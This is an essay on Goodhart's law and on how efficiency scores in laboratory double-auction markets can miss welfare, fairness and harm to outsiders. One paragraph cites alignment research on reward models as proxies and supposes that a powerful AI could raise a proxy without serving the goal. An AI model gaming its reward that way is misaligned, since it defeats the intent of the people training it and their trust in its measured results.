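# When a test confirms a proxy but misses the goal: Goodhart's law and the efficiency of laboratory markets

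## Goals, proxies and tests

Goodhart's law is the principle, first stated in economics, that a statistic tends to stop being a good guide to something once people base decisions on it. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist and adviser to the Bank of England, and writers have since extended it from monetary policy to education, policing and artificial intelligence (AI). The wider problem is that people often cannot measure what they value, so they measure something close to it and draw conclusions about the thing itself. Experimental economics offers an unusually clear example. Volunteers who trade in laboratory markets tend to reach highly efficient results, but the case for markets outside the laboratory rests on more than efficiency.

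School exams involve a goal, a test and a proxy. The goal, the condition people value and want more of, is for pupils to learn. No one can directly observe a pupil's grasp of a whole subject, so an examining board sets a test, a standard procedure for drawing out performance and recording it. The score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that people use in place of the goal. Wonkhe's *Attainment, assessment and the sawtooth effect*, an article about English school-leaving exams, describes an exam as a sample of a sample, because the questions cover part of a curriculum and the curriculum covers part of a subject. An exam on everything in A-level English Literature would last several days. The article borrows an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, in which an observer needs to watch several shots under different conditions to find out how well someone shoots.

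A proxy becomes a target when people or systems gain by raising it, or when someone uses it to choose between options. Optimisation pressure is how strongly they raise the proxy or select on it. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, model this simply. Each possible state *s* has a goal value *G(s)*, which the decision-maker cannot see, and a proxy value *M(s)*, which the decision-maker can see. The decision-maker accepts only states where *M(s)* ≥ *c*, a threshold they set. For a university choosing students, *s* is an applicant, *G(s)* is what the applicant has learned, *M(s)* is the exam grade and *c* is the entry requirement. A higher *c* means more pressure. Pressure can also come from rewards, as when a school pays teachers by results, or from training, in which a person or machine repeatedly adjusts its behaviour to improve its score.

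The psychologist Donald Campbell described an example of this pressure in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). In a schooling experiment in Texarkana, in the United States, private contractors gave extra teaching to children who had fallen behind, and were paid according to each pupil's gain in achievement-test scores. The contractors taught the answers to particular questions on the final test. When an outside evaluator found them out, they replied that the agreed goal was a higher score on that one test, and that they had delivered it. But if the score was a proxy for education, they had raised the proxy without advancing the goal. Campbell thought tests could be good indicators when teachers aimed at general competence, but lost this value once teachers aimed at the scores.

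### Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell

Goodhart made his remark in July 1975 at a monetary economics conference in Sydney. The Reserve Bank of Australia published the conference papers the following year and traces the law to his paper on monetary management in the United Kingdom. British authorities had adopted a new approach to controlling money and credit in 1971. In the paper, reprinted as *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), he called the experience "troublesome and at times unhappy".

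He later described the background in an encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart’s law* (2018). Central banks wanted to control inflation but couldn't do so directly, so they looked for an intermediate target that they might be able to control. They chose monetary aggregates, which are variously defined totals of the money in an economy. Each country tended to pick the aggregate that had been most steadily related to incomes in money terms, and hence to inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the ones the banks had relied on seemed to have fared worst. The governor of the Bank of Canada supposedly said, "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us." Goodhart's version was that any regularity found in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

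One explanation for the collapse, which the Cambridge mathematician McIntyre (2000) repeats from a popular reference book, is that financial institutions can easily invent new kinds of assets. If a central bank restrains one total, money can move into forms that the total leaves out. Goodhart claimed little for the law at first. He called it a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation, and he noted that the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 would have disturbed the old relationships anyway. The interesting part of his evidence is therefore the contrast between chosen and unchosen aggregates, but luck could also explain that contrast. An aggregate with the best record out of several has probably had some luck, so its later record would look disappointing next to its past even if no bank had reacted to the target.

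Goodhart also compared his law with the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that changing a policy alters the behaviour on which forecasts of its effects depend. He considered his law somewhat broader because it also covers the behaviour of the authorities in control. Authorities that have announced a target want to show success, and they may change their own conduct or overlook manipulation to claim it.

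The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. In *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the audit of British universities, she drew on a chapter by Keith Hoskin about the history of accountability and wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The accompanying example was the upper second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less it distinguishes one student from another. This differs from what happened to the monetary aggregates, because graduates with that degree may have learned as much as ever, even though employers can no longer use it to tell them apart. Strathern's version is also blunter than Goodhart's, which described only a tendency. Taken literally, it is too strong, since a measure can lose some of its value under pressure and still be informative.

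The third statement is Campbell's law. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits Campbell with noticing the problem before Goodhart. Campbell had presented a version of his paper in Hungary in May 1974. He was concerned with governments that judge social programmes by numbers. According to his law, the more people rely on a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

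The second half goes further than Goodhart or Strathern, and Campbell illustrated it with the police. Some departments were under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes they solved. Officers could raise it by failing to record complaints, which made the statistic less accurate. They could also raise it through plea bargaining. A burglar caught in the act might get a lighter sentence by confessing to a string of unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed. This damages justice as well as the statistic, because the burglar who confesses to the most crimes gets the best deal. Campbell took such cases seriously but admitted that his evidence was "predominantly anecdotal", so it shows that the corruption happens but not how often.

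### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

None of these statements specifies a single mechanism. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, proposed that there are at least four mechanisms, which he and David Manheim developed in a 2018 paper. They use "Goodhart effect" for cases in which optimisation makes the statistical relationship between proxy and goal collapse.

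The regressional kind comes from noise. MIRI's *New paper* (2018), a summary of the work, writes the proxy as *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is the goal and *X* is noise. Picking the largest *U* tends to select a large *X* along with a large *V*, so *V* falls short of *U*. Height helps in basketball, for instance, but the best player at the time was 6 feet 3 inches tall, and a random seven-footer would probably have been worse.

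Extremal effects arise when selection pushes the proxy beyond the range in which anyone has observed its relationship to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limits, so that a reading at the top of its scale goes with more damage than one would expect from earlier data.

In the causal kind, someone intervenes in a way that changes the proxy but not the goal. A teacher can do this crudely by altering grades, or more subtly by drilling pupils in general exam technique. Pupils' scores on two different tests used to correlate partly because some pupils were better at taking tests, so after the drilling they will probably correlate less. The pupils may be no worse off, but their scores are harder to use.

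Adversarial effects require another party with its own purposes. The stock example is a story about colonial India, where British officials are said to have paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Manheim and Garrabrant call the episode "supposed".

Regressional and extremal effects can arise from selection alone. A university that admits students by grade can run into both without changing the applicants. A causal effect requires someone to act on the system, and an adversarial effect requires at least two parties who want different things. Real cases mix these effects. The Texarkana case was adversarial because the contractors had an interest of their own, and causal because they served that interest by teaching the answers, which raised scores directly.

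Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, began studying Goodhart's law because developers train and judge these systems on proxies. Developers cannot write "be helpful and do no harm" as a formula, so they often use a reward model, which learns to predict human ratings. They then train the AI system to score well on those predictions and check the result with further tests. Manheim and Garrabrant argue that Goodhart effects matter in proportion to the power of the optimisation, and that AI provides a great deal of that power. Bloom and Nesov, in *Goodhart's Law*, an entry on a forum for alignment research, conclude that a proxy which generally serves people well could become dangerous if a powerful AI optimised for it. This could happen only if there is some way to raise the proxy without serving the goal and the system can find it.

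People can also game prediction formulas. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) applies the law in its 1975 wording to formulas of the sort that lenders use to allocate credit. Such a formula is built from honest historical data, but future applicants who know it can adjust their own figures to get a better result.

### Invalid proxies and Goodhart effects

Some readers of the taxonomy doubt that the regressional kind belongs in it. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum post, points out that height was an imperfect guide to basketball ability before anyone selected players by it, and that it need not be a worse guide among the very tall. On that view, selection has not made the proxy collapse. Manheim and Garrabrant, by contrast, call this kind the most fundamental because it affects every inexact proxy.

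The objection fits Goodhart's wording better. In the equation *U* = *V* + *X*, the relationship stays the same however hard anyone selects, although according to the post the correlation is usually weaker within a narrow band of high scorers. Whether or not this counts as Goodhart's law, a decision-maker who takes the top scores at face value will still expect too much, and the error will grow as selection becomes more severe.

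A more important distinction is between a proxy that never captured the goal and one that captured it until people began to optimise it. Suppose a school assessed pupils' understanding of history by their handwriting. The marks would be nearly worthless from the first day, even without coaching or cheating. Specialists in testing would say the assessment has low construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Now suppose the school sets a well-designed history paper, and its marks agree closely with what pupils know. After some years teachers learn to predict the questions and teach little else, and the agreement weakens, which is a Goodhart effect. Manheim (2020) likewise separates the task of specifying metrics closer to the goal from the problems that arise from using them.

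An investigator can detect the handwriting problem by comparing marks with some independent sign of historical understanding, even before anything depends on the marks. Detecting the coaching problem takes two such comparisons, one before the pressure begins and one after. Fresh questions or lower stakes may fix the history paper, but they won't help the handwriting test. Passing one check gives no assurance on the other, because a test can measure the wrong thing even if nobody is gaming it, and a test that passed every trial may fail once careers depend on it.

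The faults can also combine. A history exam without essays may be a fair guide to essay writing as long as teachers cover the whole subject, because pupils who know the examined material well also tend to write good essays. If teachers then drop essays to make time for the examined material, leaving essays out of the exam starts to harm the pupils, though it was harmless before.

In a laboratory market, the experimenter tells each buyer what a unit is worth and each seller what it costs, lets them trade, and calculates efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that they achieved. The traders pursue their own profits, and no one uses the efficiency score to decide which market rules to keep. A high score can therefore be genuine and still be a poor guide to welfare, fairness or anything else people want from markets, which is a problem of validity. Goodhart effects become possible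 when someone bases decisions on the score, for example by testing several sets of trading rules and adopting the highest-scoring one, or by redesigning a public institution to raise its score.

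## How a laboratory market is scored for efficiency

Experimenters assign the values and costs in a laboratory market because they need to know all of them to calculate efficiency, and no one knows them all in an ordinary market.

### The experiment, step by step

The economist Vernon Smith began running markets of this kind with students in 1955. *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (Smith, 1962) describes ten of them. Smith divided each group at random into buyers and sellers and gave everyone a card with a number that no one else could see. A buyer's number was the most they could pay for one unit of an imaginary good, and a seller's number was the least they could accept. Each trader was to think of the difference between their number and the price they traded at as profit.

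The students traded in a double auction. Any buyer could raise a hand and call out a bid, any seller could call out an offer, and anyone on the other side could accept. Acceptance was binding, and the two traders then dropped out until the end of the period, which lasted five to ten minutes. Smith then reopened the market with the same cards, and every buyer again wanted a unit and every seller again had one to sell. The traders never learned the numbers on each other's cards, but they heard every bid, offer and accepted price, and could use that information in the next period. Edward Chamberlin, whose 1948 experiment Smith adapted, had let students walk around and bargain in pairs for a single period, which gave them much less to learn from.

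Most of Smith's early subjects traded for imaginary profits. He thought they were still highly motivated, but one market suggested that real money mattered when a trade offered little or no profit. Every seller had a card listing a cost of $3.10, so the price should have fallen to $3.10. It stayed about 20 cents higher because a seller who accepted $3.10 would have gained nothing. Smith repeated the design with real payments, including five cents for each completed trade, and by the third period every trade took place at $3.10. Cash profits later became standard in laboratory markets.

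### Induced value

A student has no use for an imaginary good, so the experimenter has to give it a value. In 1976 Smith published an account of how payments do this, which he called induced value theory. The experimenter promises to redeem each buyer's units for set amounts of money, and pays each seller the price they obtained minus a set cost. Suppose a buyer can redeem *q* units for *R(q)* in total and pays a price *p* for each. The buyer earns

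*R(q)* − *pq*.

The theory assumes that subjects always prefer more money to less, which economists call nonsatiation. A buyer's satisfaction *U* then rises with earnings, so the quantity that maximises *R(q)* − *pq* also maximises *U*(*R(q)* − *pq*). The buyer should keep buying until the next unit would redeem for less than its price. This holds for any increasing *U*, so the experimenter can draw the demand curve without knowing anything else about buyers' tastes. The same reasoning gives the supply curve.

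Smith recognised that the assumption could fail. Trading takes effort, which may outweigh a very small profit, and the five-cent payment was a remedy for that. Subjects may also enjoy the game for its own sake, or care about what other people in the room earn. The theory also takes values as settled before trading starts, but the economist Friedrich Hayek believed that people work out what goods are worth to them partly through competition (Al-Ubaydli, Boettke and Albrecht, 2022, *Testing the Hayek hypothesis*).

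### The formula and a worked example

Suppose a buyer with value *v* trades with a seller with cost *c* at price *p*. The buyer gains *v* − *p* and the seller gains *p* − *c*. Together they gain *v* − *c*, because the price only moves money from one to the other. The surplus is the sum of these gains over all trades, and

efficiency = surplus achieved ÷ largest possible surplus.

Suppose three buyers value a unit at 10, 8 and 5, three sellers have costs of 2, 4 and 7, and each can trade one unit. The surplus is the total value to buyers minus the total cost to sellers. It is largest when the buyers at 10 and 8 get the units that cost 2 and 4, which gives (10 + 8) − (2 + 4) = 12. A third trade, between the buyer at 5 and the seller at 7, would reduce it by 2. At a single price of 6, those two prefer to stay out, and the other four trade without anyone directing them. Economists call this a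 competitive equilibrium price because buyers want exactly as many units as sellers want to sell. Any price between 5 and 7 would have the same result here.

But traders who bargain separately may not settle on a single price. They could pair off as follows:

| Buyer's value | Seller's cost | Price | Buyer's profit | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 8.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 8 | 4 | 6.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
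| 5 | 2 | 3.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

All six people make a profit, and there are three trades instead of two. Yet the surplus is only 10, so efficiency is 10 ÷ 12, or 83%. The buyer at 5 took a cheap unit that someone else valued more, and the buyer at 10 had to buy from the most expensive seller. Economists call traders such as the buyer at 5 and the seller at 7 extra-marginal, meaning they would not trade at the equilibrium price. Efficiency can also fall when a worthwhile trade never happens. If only the buyer at 10 and the seller at 2 had traded, the surplus would have been 8 and efficiency 67%.

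Extra trades can do much more damage than in this example. In Smith's first market, the buyers and sellers had matching numbers, and he noted that everyone could conceivably trade, with the $3.25 buyer paying the $3.25 seller, the $3.00 buyer paying the $3.00 seller, and so on. Trading this way would have produced the greatest possible number of trades and an efficiency of zero.

### How people score

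In 1962 Smith used two measures rather than an efficiency score. He counted trades by buyers and sellers who should have been unable to trade at the equilibrium price, and he measured how far prices strayed from that price with a coefficient α, the typical deviation as a percentage of the equilibrium price. In the first market, where the equilibrium price was $2.00, five buyers and five sellers should have been unable to trade. Over five periods, only one of those buyers and one of those sellers traded, both in the fourth, and α fell from 11.8% to 3.5%. Prices moved strongly towards equilibrium in eight of the ten markets. The exceptions were a market in which all sellers had the same cost and one in which only sellers could call out prices. Smith wrote of "buyers' rent" instead of the usual "consumer surplus" because he did not want to suggest anything about welfare.

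Between April 2013 and November 2017, classes using MobLab, an online teaching platform, ran about 9,000 periods of similar markets. In the most common version, five buyers and five sellers could each trade up to three units. Mean efficiency was 81.5%. The median was higher because some periods with very low efficiency pulled the mean down. Community college students averaged 69.5%.

Most of these students earned no money from their trades, and most classes played only one or two periods. A curve fitted to the data projects efficiency of about 92% with repetition, even after 25 periods. This projection depends on a small part of the data, since only 469 observations came from the fourth period or later. It is still plausible, because subjects in a comparable laboratory experiment published in 1984 reached about 96% by periods seven to nine. Teachers also chose the values and costs, and none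 used a known design in which gains are very unequal and prices converge more slowly. The average therefore describes the markets that teachers like to demonstrate, where prices may converge more readily than in others.

Both kinds of loss from the worked example were common. Trades involving extra-marginal buyers or sellers accounted for 47.4% of the lost surplus, and profitable trades that no one made accounted for the rest. Extra-marginal trades accounted for a smaller share of the loss in markets with six or fewer players (31.2%) than in those with 36 or more (52.7%).

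The MobLab data also show that markets with stable prices are not always highly efficient. The correlation between price volatility and efficiency was only −0.07 in the first three periods, and strengthened to −0.41 in later periods, once students had some experience of the same market. Ranking the early markets by Smith's α could therefore give a quite different order from ranking them by efficiency.

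### Traders that bid at random

In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced human traders with computer programs to test whether high efficiency scores come from traders seeking profit and learning from prices. Buyer programs picked each bid at random between zero and the value of the unit, and seller programs picked each offer at random between the unit's cost and an upper limit. The programs had no memory or strategy, but efficiency came close to 100%. Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency of a double auction comes largely from its structure, whatever the traders' motivation, intelligence or learning.

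The worked example helps explain this result. Suppose no one trades at a loss and trading continues until no remaining pair could profit. The buyer at 5 and the seller at 7 cannot trade with each other. If both stay out, the surplus is 12. If one of them finds a partner, the other eventually will too, and the surplus is 10. These are the only possible outcomes, so the market scores at least 83% however badly people bid. Random bidding also tends to favour buyers with high values and sellers with low costs. For example, the buyer at 10 bids above 5 about half the time, which the buyer at 5 can never do.

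Some markets have a lower floor, as Smith's mirrored cards show. But if random programs can score close to 100%, a score of 95% is very little evidence of people's skill. Efficiency would then have low construct validity as a measure of how well traders reason. It is better suited to comparing sets of trading rules.

Critics have replied that the programs are less mindless than they look. Gode and Sunder described the limit on bids as a budget constraint, part of the discipline that a market imposes. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, argue that it is not a budget constraint. A budget stops buyers from bidding more money than they have, but a buyer with plenty of money can still bid more than the unit is worth to them. To enforce the limit through budgets, the organisers of a market would have to find out each buyer's private value and confiscate any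 money the buyer held above it.

Gjerstad and Shachat show that the limit amounts to individual rationality, the refusal of any trade that would leave one worse off. A buyer who starts with *M* and pays *b* for a unit worth *v* ends up with *M* − *b* + *v*. This is at least *M* exactly when *b* ≤ *v*, which is the rule the programs followed. Gode and Sunder also ran programs without the limit, and these did not reach efficient outcomes. Gjerstad and Shachat conclude that efficiency depends on the traders' behaviour as well as the market's rules. *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* makes a similar case. The programs do not maximise anything, but each trade improves their position, and they demand less as the price rises, as textbook consumers do.

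The second complaint is about Gode and Sunder's claim that their prices converged towards equilibrium. When Gjerstad and Shachat simulated the programs, the median standard deviation of prices within a period was 8.53, compared with 1.70 for human subjects who had some experience of the market. Gjerstad and Shachat think stable prices require some form of learning. The MobLab markets partly support this. Within a period, students' prices bounced up and down much as they would under random bidding, with a correlation of −0.46 between one price change and the next, compared with a predicted −0.50. But the range of prices narrowed from one period to the next, which programs without a memory cannot achieve.

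The critics seem right about markets outside the laboratory, where the refusal to trade at a loss has to come from the traders. In the laboratory, it can be one of the rules. Smith told sellers never to sell below the number on their card, and MobLab's price slider turned red when a student was about to lose money. Whether the refusal counts as a market rule or as the traders' own behavior, it is a very modest requirement. The programs still reached high efficiency without forecasting, bargaining or learning, so a narrower version of the central finding survives. The trading rules produce most of the efficiency, provided that the traders turn down losses.

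These rules can be surprisingly minor. LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2008), in *Allocative efficiency and traders' protection under zero intelligence behavior*, reproduced the high scores and traced them to a rule that Gode and Sunder had mentioned only as a simplification. After every trade, the simulated market cancelled all outstanding bids and offers, and the remaining programs drew new ones. With 200 traders, mean efficiency under this rule was 91.0%. When bids and offers stayed in place, so that each program had only one chance to name a price, the mean fell to 49.7%, even though the programs bid in the same way. The worst of the 500 runs with cancellation was more efficient than the best run without it.

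### Resale and speculation

Smith's buyers could not resell what they had bought, and most later experiments kept this restriction. In principle, resale should raise efficiency. Suppose the three pairs in the table have traded, and each seller's cost is what the unit would be worth to them if they kept it. The seller with a cost of 7 could then buy a unit for 6 from the buyer who values it at 5. Each would gain 1, and the surplus would rise from 10 to 12. LiCalzi and colleagues cite a 1975 proof by Hurwicz, Radner and Reiter that unlimited resale eventually leads even random traders to an outcome on which no one can improve without harming someone else. The proof assumes that traders refuse losses and that their trades do not affect outsiders.

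However, people who can resell also speculate, so they sometimes accept trades that would lose money given the value or cost on their own card. The buyer with a value of 5 might pay 7.50 to the seller with a cost of 7, hoping to resell the unit to the buyer with a value of 10. If the period ended before any other trade, the surplus would be 5 − 7 = −2, and efficiency would be −17%.

Sherstyuk, Phankitnirundorn and Roberts (2020) observed such losses in *Randomized Double Auctions*. In each period they gave 8 to 12 traders a random number of units and let everyone both buy and sell. Each additional unit a trader held was worth less to them than the one before. With inexperienced traders, efficiency averaged 65% over the first ten periods and 78% over the next ten. In a single session with experienced traders, it averaged almost 99%. Efficiency was negative in some periods, typically when there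 was little to gain from trade. Sherstyuk and colleagues found that most reselling came from traders who had little or nothing to gain at equilibrium prices, and they suggest that many of these people traded because they had nothing else to do.

Besides resale, traders in these markets had to deal with supply that changed at random every period and with not knowing whether they would be buyers or sellers. When the researchers arranged the same random supplies so that most traders stayed in one role, inexperienced traders averaged 85% efficiency, even though they could still resell.

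The score also depends on how periods are averaged. When the possible gains in a period are very small, a small loss can produce a huge negative percentage, and a simple average gives that period as much weight as one with large gains. Sherstyuk and colleagues therefore also divided the total surplus achieved across all periods by the total possible. This raised the scores for the same trades from 65% to 70% and from 78% to 89%.

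Markets work less well when goods keep their value from one period to the next. Dickhaut, Lin and colleagues (2010) describe markets with resale that produce price bubbles, which disappear only after traders have gained experience over repeated sessions. *Retrading, production, and asset market performance* (Gjerstad, Porter and colleagues, 2015) also contrasts goods that people consume at once, whose prices settle quickly, with assets that they can resell. The standard experiment resembles a market for fresh fish more than one for houses or shares, and its high efficiency scores apply to markets for goods that are consumed at once.

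### Conventions and classrooms

The economist John List ran the experiment at conventions for collectors of sports memorabilia. Professional dealers acted as sellers and visiting collectors as buyers, and they bargained at the dealers' tables instead of in a double auction. According to the review by Al-Ubaydli and colleagues, average efficiency was 90%, rising to 95% from the third period on, which is high for such loosely organised trading. But efficiency varied with the participants. Children under 13 averaged 69%, with 89% among those who often traded collectibles and about 49% among those who rarely did.

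In a smaller follow-up with adults, efficiency was highest when experienced buyers faced inexperienced sellers and lowest when both sides were experienced. List ran only one session of each combination, so the differences may be due to chance. The reviewers count 90% or more as a "large" share of the possible gains, but they call that threshold informal and arbitrary.

*A classroom market experiment* draws on more than ten years of teaching and covers 243 markets in which first-year students walked around and made deals in pairs. Buyers had values of 40 or 20, and sellers had costs of 30 or 10. The average price matched the equilibrium price, to the nearest pound, in only about 5% of markets. Most markets had too many trades, and in about 70% at least one person traded who would have stayed out at equilibrium. The students still achieved around 90% of the possible surplus. An efficiency score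 this high is therefore compatible with widely scattered prices and with the wrong people trading in most markets.

### What a high score establishes

A score of 95% means that the traders captured 95% of the money they could have gained between them, given the values and costs the experimenter assigned. Units went mostly from sellers with low costs to buyers with high values, and few worthwhile trades were missed. When this happens in a double auction, it is a substantial finding about the trading rules, because each trader knows only their own numbers and no one is in charge of matching them. The finding holds for the kind of good and the amount of practice in the experiment. The score counts only the traders' total gains, not how they are divided or how the trades affect anyone else. No one can compute it for a working market, because the formula requires every trader's true value or cost.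 List had to assign these numbers himself even when the traders were dealers at the conventions with years of experience.

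## What the efficiency score leaves out

Even if the numbers on the cards are exactly what each unit is worth to the traders, a market that scores 100% may still harm other people through its trades. Nearly all the gains may go to one side, and the goods may go to people with money to spend instead of the people they would help most.

### Harm to people outside the trade

In the earlier example, buyers valued a unit at 10, 8 and 5, sellers had costs of 2, 4 and 7, and two trades gave the best score. Now suppose that making each unit also produces smoke, which does 7 worth of harm to the neighbours. Economists call this an externality, a harm or benefit that a trade causes to people who are not party to it. To count it, one subtracts it from the surplus:

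net surplus = Σ(*v* − *c*) − total harm.

| Trades made | Traders' surplus | Usual efficiency | Harm | Net surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| One (10 buys from 2) | 8 | 67% | 7 | 1 |
| Two (10 and 8 buy from 2 and 4) | 12 | 100% | 14 | −2 |
| Three (everyone trades) | 10 | 83% | 21 | −11 |

The second trade adds 4 to the traders' gains and 7 to the neighbours' losses, so only the first trade should happen. The usual score gives that outcome 67%, and gives 100% when both trades happen, which is worse than no trade at all. At a price of 6, the buyer at 8 and the seller at 4 each earn 2 by trading, and neither pays for the smoke. A tax of 7 on each sale would stop them by raising the sellers' costs to 9, 11 and 14, and only the buyer at 10 would still find a seller.

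Standard theory predicts that without such a tax, people will trade as if the harm did not exist. Plott (1983) tested this with students in *Externalities and Corrective Policies in Experimental Markets*. He noted that policymakers had trouble believing the theory because people are aware of others and care about them.

Six buyers and six sellers traded in a double auction, and each could trade several units. Along with the usual values or costs, everyone received a damage schedule, which showed how much their earnings would fall as the total number of trades rose. Every trade therefore hurt all twelve people, including the two who made it. Near the equilibrium, one more trade cost each person about 4 cents, or about 48 cents in total. The two traders each received 5 cents for making it, which covered their share of the damage, and the other ten people bore the rest.

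Supply and demand alone predicted 24 trades at $2.44, but once the damage from trading was included, the most efficient number of trades was 13. Plott ran two sessions without any corrective policy. In the last two periods of each, the students made 24 trades three times and 26 once, at average prices within 2.2 cents of the prediction. Results like these would score close to 100% if the damage were left out. When Plott included it, efficiency averaged −44.5% after the first two periods, meaning that the students as a group would have earned more by not trading.

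He then tried three remedies, with two sessions for each. Under a quantity limit, the market closed after 13 trades. Students rushed to trade, random draws settled ties, and some of the trades went to buyers with low values or sellers with high costs. Efficiency averaged 34.4%. A tax on each sale, equal to the damage from one more trade at the best volume, raised efficiency to 93.3%. Tradable licences raised it to 98.3%. Plott handed out 13 licences. Sellers needed one for each unit, and anyone could buy or sell licences in a second auction. Without this auction, efficiency could not have exceeded 46%, because many licences first went to the wrong people.

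The gap between the tax and the licences may mean little, because many of the students who traded licences had taken part in laboratory markets before and the students under the other policies had not. The low score for the quantity limit also depends partly on the design. Several people's values or costs would have kept them out of an orderly market by only a few cents, and some of them got in when traders scrambled for places. Plott could set all three policies correctly because he had written the damage schedules himself, whereas a regulator would have to estimate the harm.

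### Whether trading makes people disregard harm

Plott's students ignored the harm, but they might have ignored it outside a market too. Armin Falk and Nora Szech compared choices made alone with choices made in a market in *Morals and Markets* (2013), an experiment with 787 participants in Bonn. Some people chose on their own between receiving €10 and saving a laboratory mouse. The mice were left over from animal research and would otherwise have died. In the market version, a buyer and a seller bargained over how to divide €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. Of the people who chose alone, 45.9% took the money. In the two-person market, 72.2% of sellers were willing to accept €10 or less, as were 75.9% in markets with several buyers and sellers. Falk and Szech concluded that trading in a market tends to lower moral values.

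Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same data. They argued that the people who chose alone were the ones in a typical market, because taking or leaving a fixed price is more like ordinary shopping than haggling is. They also thought the number of dead mice mattered more than the offers people made. By that measure, the two situations hardly differed, at 45.9% and 47.7%.

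A person choosing alone could let a mouse die, but in the market two people had to agree, so one might have expected fewer deaths there. Falk and Szech put the expected figure at 21.1%, the chance that two people picked at random would both accept €10 (0.459 × 0.459). Breyer and Weimann replied that someone who wants €14 can still make a deal with someone who will take €6. They are right that 21.1% is too low, but the size of the error depends on how many people would accept small sums.

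A simpler problem is that Falk and Szech changed several things at once. The people who chose alone decided once, but the traders played ten rounds and were paid for one picked at random. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, varied the market and the number of rounds separately. Students in Zurich could take up to 20 Swiss francs or have the experimenters donate 60 francs towards surgery for a leprosy patient in India. With one round, 41.2% of those outside the market and 41.8% of those in it would accept 10 francs or less instead of the donation. With ten rounds, the figures were 69.4% and 74.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

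Repetition therefore explained most of the original effect. Part of the effect of repetition comes from the scoring, because both teams used the lowest amount each person would accept in any of the ten rounds, so someone who gave in once counted as willing. Based on each person's median round, the figures were 57.1% outside the market and 56.6% in it, still higher than with a single round.

Falk and Szech had also seen prices fall in their larger markets and took this as a further sign of moral decline. Sutter, Huber and colleagues (2019), in *Where to look for the morals in markets?*, found that prices depended mostly on whether there were more buyers or sellers, and Falk and Szech's larger markets had two more sellers than buyers. Moral concern affected the number of trades instead. People made nearly all the trades they could when trades did no harm, but fewer when each trade cancelled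 a donation for measles vaccines.

Björn Bartling, Roberto Weber and Lan Yao studied a market closer to ordinary shopping in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (2015). Firms could sell a cheap product that harmed a third party or a costlier one that did not, and both kinds stayed on the market. Swiss participants chose the harmless product 14 percentage points more often when deciding individually than when buying in the market, as Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman report in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*. The difference was not statistically significant in every analysis, and it was slightly larger in China. According to the entry on the 2015 paper in FORRT's online catalogue of replications, a 2019 study again found substantial social responsibility, and whether the harm fell on a few people or many made little difference.

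In these experiments, each person could trade only one unit, so a refusal usually prevented a trade. In many real markets, someone who refuses can expect another trader to step in. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that this was an important reason why people in markets disregard harm, and that the experiments had missed it. They ran markets in which trades cancelled vaccine donations, and measured how many people tried to make trades that earned them very little and did comparatively large harm. The share was 16% when each person could trade one unit, 32% when each could trade three but a refusal still made a difference, and 83% when any one trader could serve the whole market. In that last case, the number of trades was about what completely selfish people would have made.

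Participants in all of these markets considered such trades about equally inappropriate, so most of the last group traded knowing that others would disapprove. The same reasoning may explain Plott's results, since his students could each trade several units and easily replace one another.

Findings in this area vary greatly with the design of the experiment. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, had 45 research teams each design a test of whether competition affects moral behaviour, and ran all the tests online with 18,123 people in total. On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The true effect varied between designs by about twice as much, and one design gave a clear result in the other direction. Even the wording of the instructions can matter. Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2024), in *Doing the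 right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation*, found that people were more willing to gain at someone else's expense when the instructions described the choice as a sale, and less willing when the instructions made it obvious that they could have been in the other person's place.

The claim that markets generally corrupt people therefore goes beyond the evidence. For the efficiency score, the cause makes little difference, because the harm to the neighbours is just as large if the traders would have ignored it anyway.

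### Who gets the gains

Even a score that subtracts the harm doesn't measure how the remaining gains are divided. Plott compared his students' incomes in the final periods and found that almost everyone did better under any of the three policies than with no policy. If they had voted in their own interest, the quantity limit would have beaten the licences by six votes to five and tied with the tax at six votes each, although it was by far the least efficient of the three. Plott's conclusion that a majority would choose the limit is slightly too strong, because the limit only tied with the tax. The limit was so inefficient partly because a few people earned much less under it. One seller averaged 37 cents a period under the limit and 92 cents with licences.

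Two markets can also have the same efficiency score but divide the earnings differently between buyers and sellers. In the worked example without smoke, efficiency is 100% whether the price is just above 5 or just below 7. At the lower price, the buyers together earn about 8 and the sellers about 4, and at the higher price these amounts are reversed.

Smith described a far more lopsided market in his 1976 account of induced value. All the sellers had the same cost, and there were more of them than the buyers needed, so competition pushed the price down to that cost. At equilibrium, each buyer earned $1.15 a trade, and each seller earned only the 5-cent payment for completing a trade. This outcome had a perfect efficiency score, and the buyers received 96% of the money.

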